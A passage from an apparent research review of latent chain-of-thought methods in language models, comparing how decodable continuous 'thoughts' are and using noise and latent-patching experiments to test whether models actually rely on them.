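Coconut and CODI did worse here than answering directly. CODI reached 52.7% on a smaller model in the SIM-CoT experiments, so these baselines probably understate what unsupervised latent reasoning can do. Render-of-Thought is a better comparison because, like CALR, it uses 32 continuous latents. CALR uses 32 latents where written reasoning averages 127 tokens, but it scores 17 percentage points lower on GSM8K and 37 lower on GSM-Hard.

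The recognition model recovered 74% of the gold trace's arithmetic steps from CALR's latents. When the researchers compared the same decoded text with another problem's solution, the match was only 7%. This is good evidence that the latents can be decoded. However, an engineer needs to distinguish a clearly decoded "5 × 8 = 45" from an unreadable vector, and in this score both count as failures to match the gold trace. The score also combines problems that CALR got right with those it got wrong.

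Another test does narrow down where CALR's errors arise, though only on average. The reader answered 96.7% of problems correctly from latents made from the gold traces, but 62.5% from latents that CALR generated. Most failures therefore begin while CALR is generating its latents.

CALR's training method may also offer a way to produce a corrected vector. An engineer could change 45 to 40 in the decoded solution, render the page again and compress it into new latents. They could then replace the suspect block with its new version and regenerate the later blocks, much as they would edit a written step. They should first check whether a page containing "5 × 8 = 45" decodes to 45, since the recognition model might correct the arithmetic itself. Each latent draws on the whole page, so a small correction could change more than one block.

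Stronger compression can make this impossible. *OneLatent* (Lv, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also supervises with rendered solutions, but compresses the reasoning into a single latent token. Average accuracy is 2.21% lower than with written reasoning, and the output is about 11 times shorter. People can inspect the rendered pages used for training, but a failed run has only one vector, with no earlier or later thoughts to compare it with.

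### When a readable thought does not decide the answer

The main objection to this supervision is that it can make a thought readable without making the model use it. Cui and colleagues compared two weakly supervised methods, Coconut and CODI, with two that supervise the thoughts more closely, SIM-CoT (applied to CODI) and CoLaR, which trains each latent to match the average of several consecutive written tokens. After the latent phase, they added random noise about 100 times as large as the latent vector. They added the same noise to the last written token before the answer in an ordinary chain of thought. The table shows accuracy on Llama 1B before and after the noise.

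| Method | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 37.0% → 20.6% | 99.4% → 99.4% |
| CODI | 55.6% → 27.5% | 100.0% → 99.6% |
| SIM-CoT | 56.0% → 10.1% | 100.0% → 97.6% |
| CoLaR | 25.2% → 3.3% | 98.2% → 60.9% |
| Written steps | 61.7% → 0.03% | 90.6% → 0.4% |

SIM-CoT's result on ProsQA supports the objection. SIM-CoT trains a model's thoughts to decode into written steps, yet severe noise barely affected the model's answers. As with DLR, correcting a decoded step on this task might not change the answer.

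The arithmetic results are harder to interpret because a large drop in accuracy does not prove that the answer relied on the content of the thought. Adding noise to one token made written reasoning collapse even though the rest of the solution was still readable, so the noise itself probably disrupts the model. On GPT-2, all four latent methods kept between 11% and 20% of their arithmetic accuracy, and Coconut, which is weakly supervised, kept the least. That doesn't fit the researchers' conclusion that stronger supervision reduces shortcuts, although the Llama results do.

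They also conclude that stronger supervision leaves less room for several candidate solutions. CoLaR on GPT-2 gave an average of 3.2 different answers in 100 samples, compared with 15.8 for the modified Coconut. But SIM-CoT gave slightly more different answers than CODI on both base models, so the effect may be specific to CoLaR. Fewer candidates would be an advantage for debugging.

Supporters of supervised latents can reply that intervention tests show whether the model uses what a decoder reads. CALR provides the best example. Wei and colleagues paired problems that had the same final answer but a different first intermediate result. They copied the partner's second block of latents into the original run and had the model regenerate the last two blocks. For Carmen's problem, a suitable partner would have 2 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 10 sudokus at 5 minutes each, which gives 20 +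 50 = 70. If the model used the copied 20 with Carmen's own sudokus, it would answer 20 + 40 = 60 instead of 70.

The model gave the answer implied by the copied result for 75% of one set of 120 problems and 80% of another. When the researchers changed only what the reader saw, without regenerating the later blocks, the rate was 0.8%. Copying from a partner with the same intermediate result but a different final answer left the original answer correct in 87.5% and 82.5% of cases, which matched replacing a block with itself. The later blocks therefore use the intermediate result and carry its effect to the answer.

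Researchers could turn this into a test of error localization by decoding each failed run, predicting which block contains the first error, and replacing that block with one from a correct run. They would then check whether this repairs the answer more often than replacing any other block.
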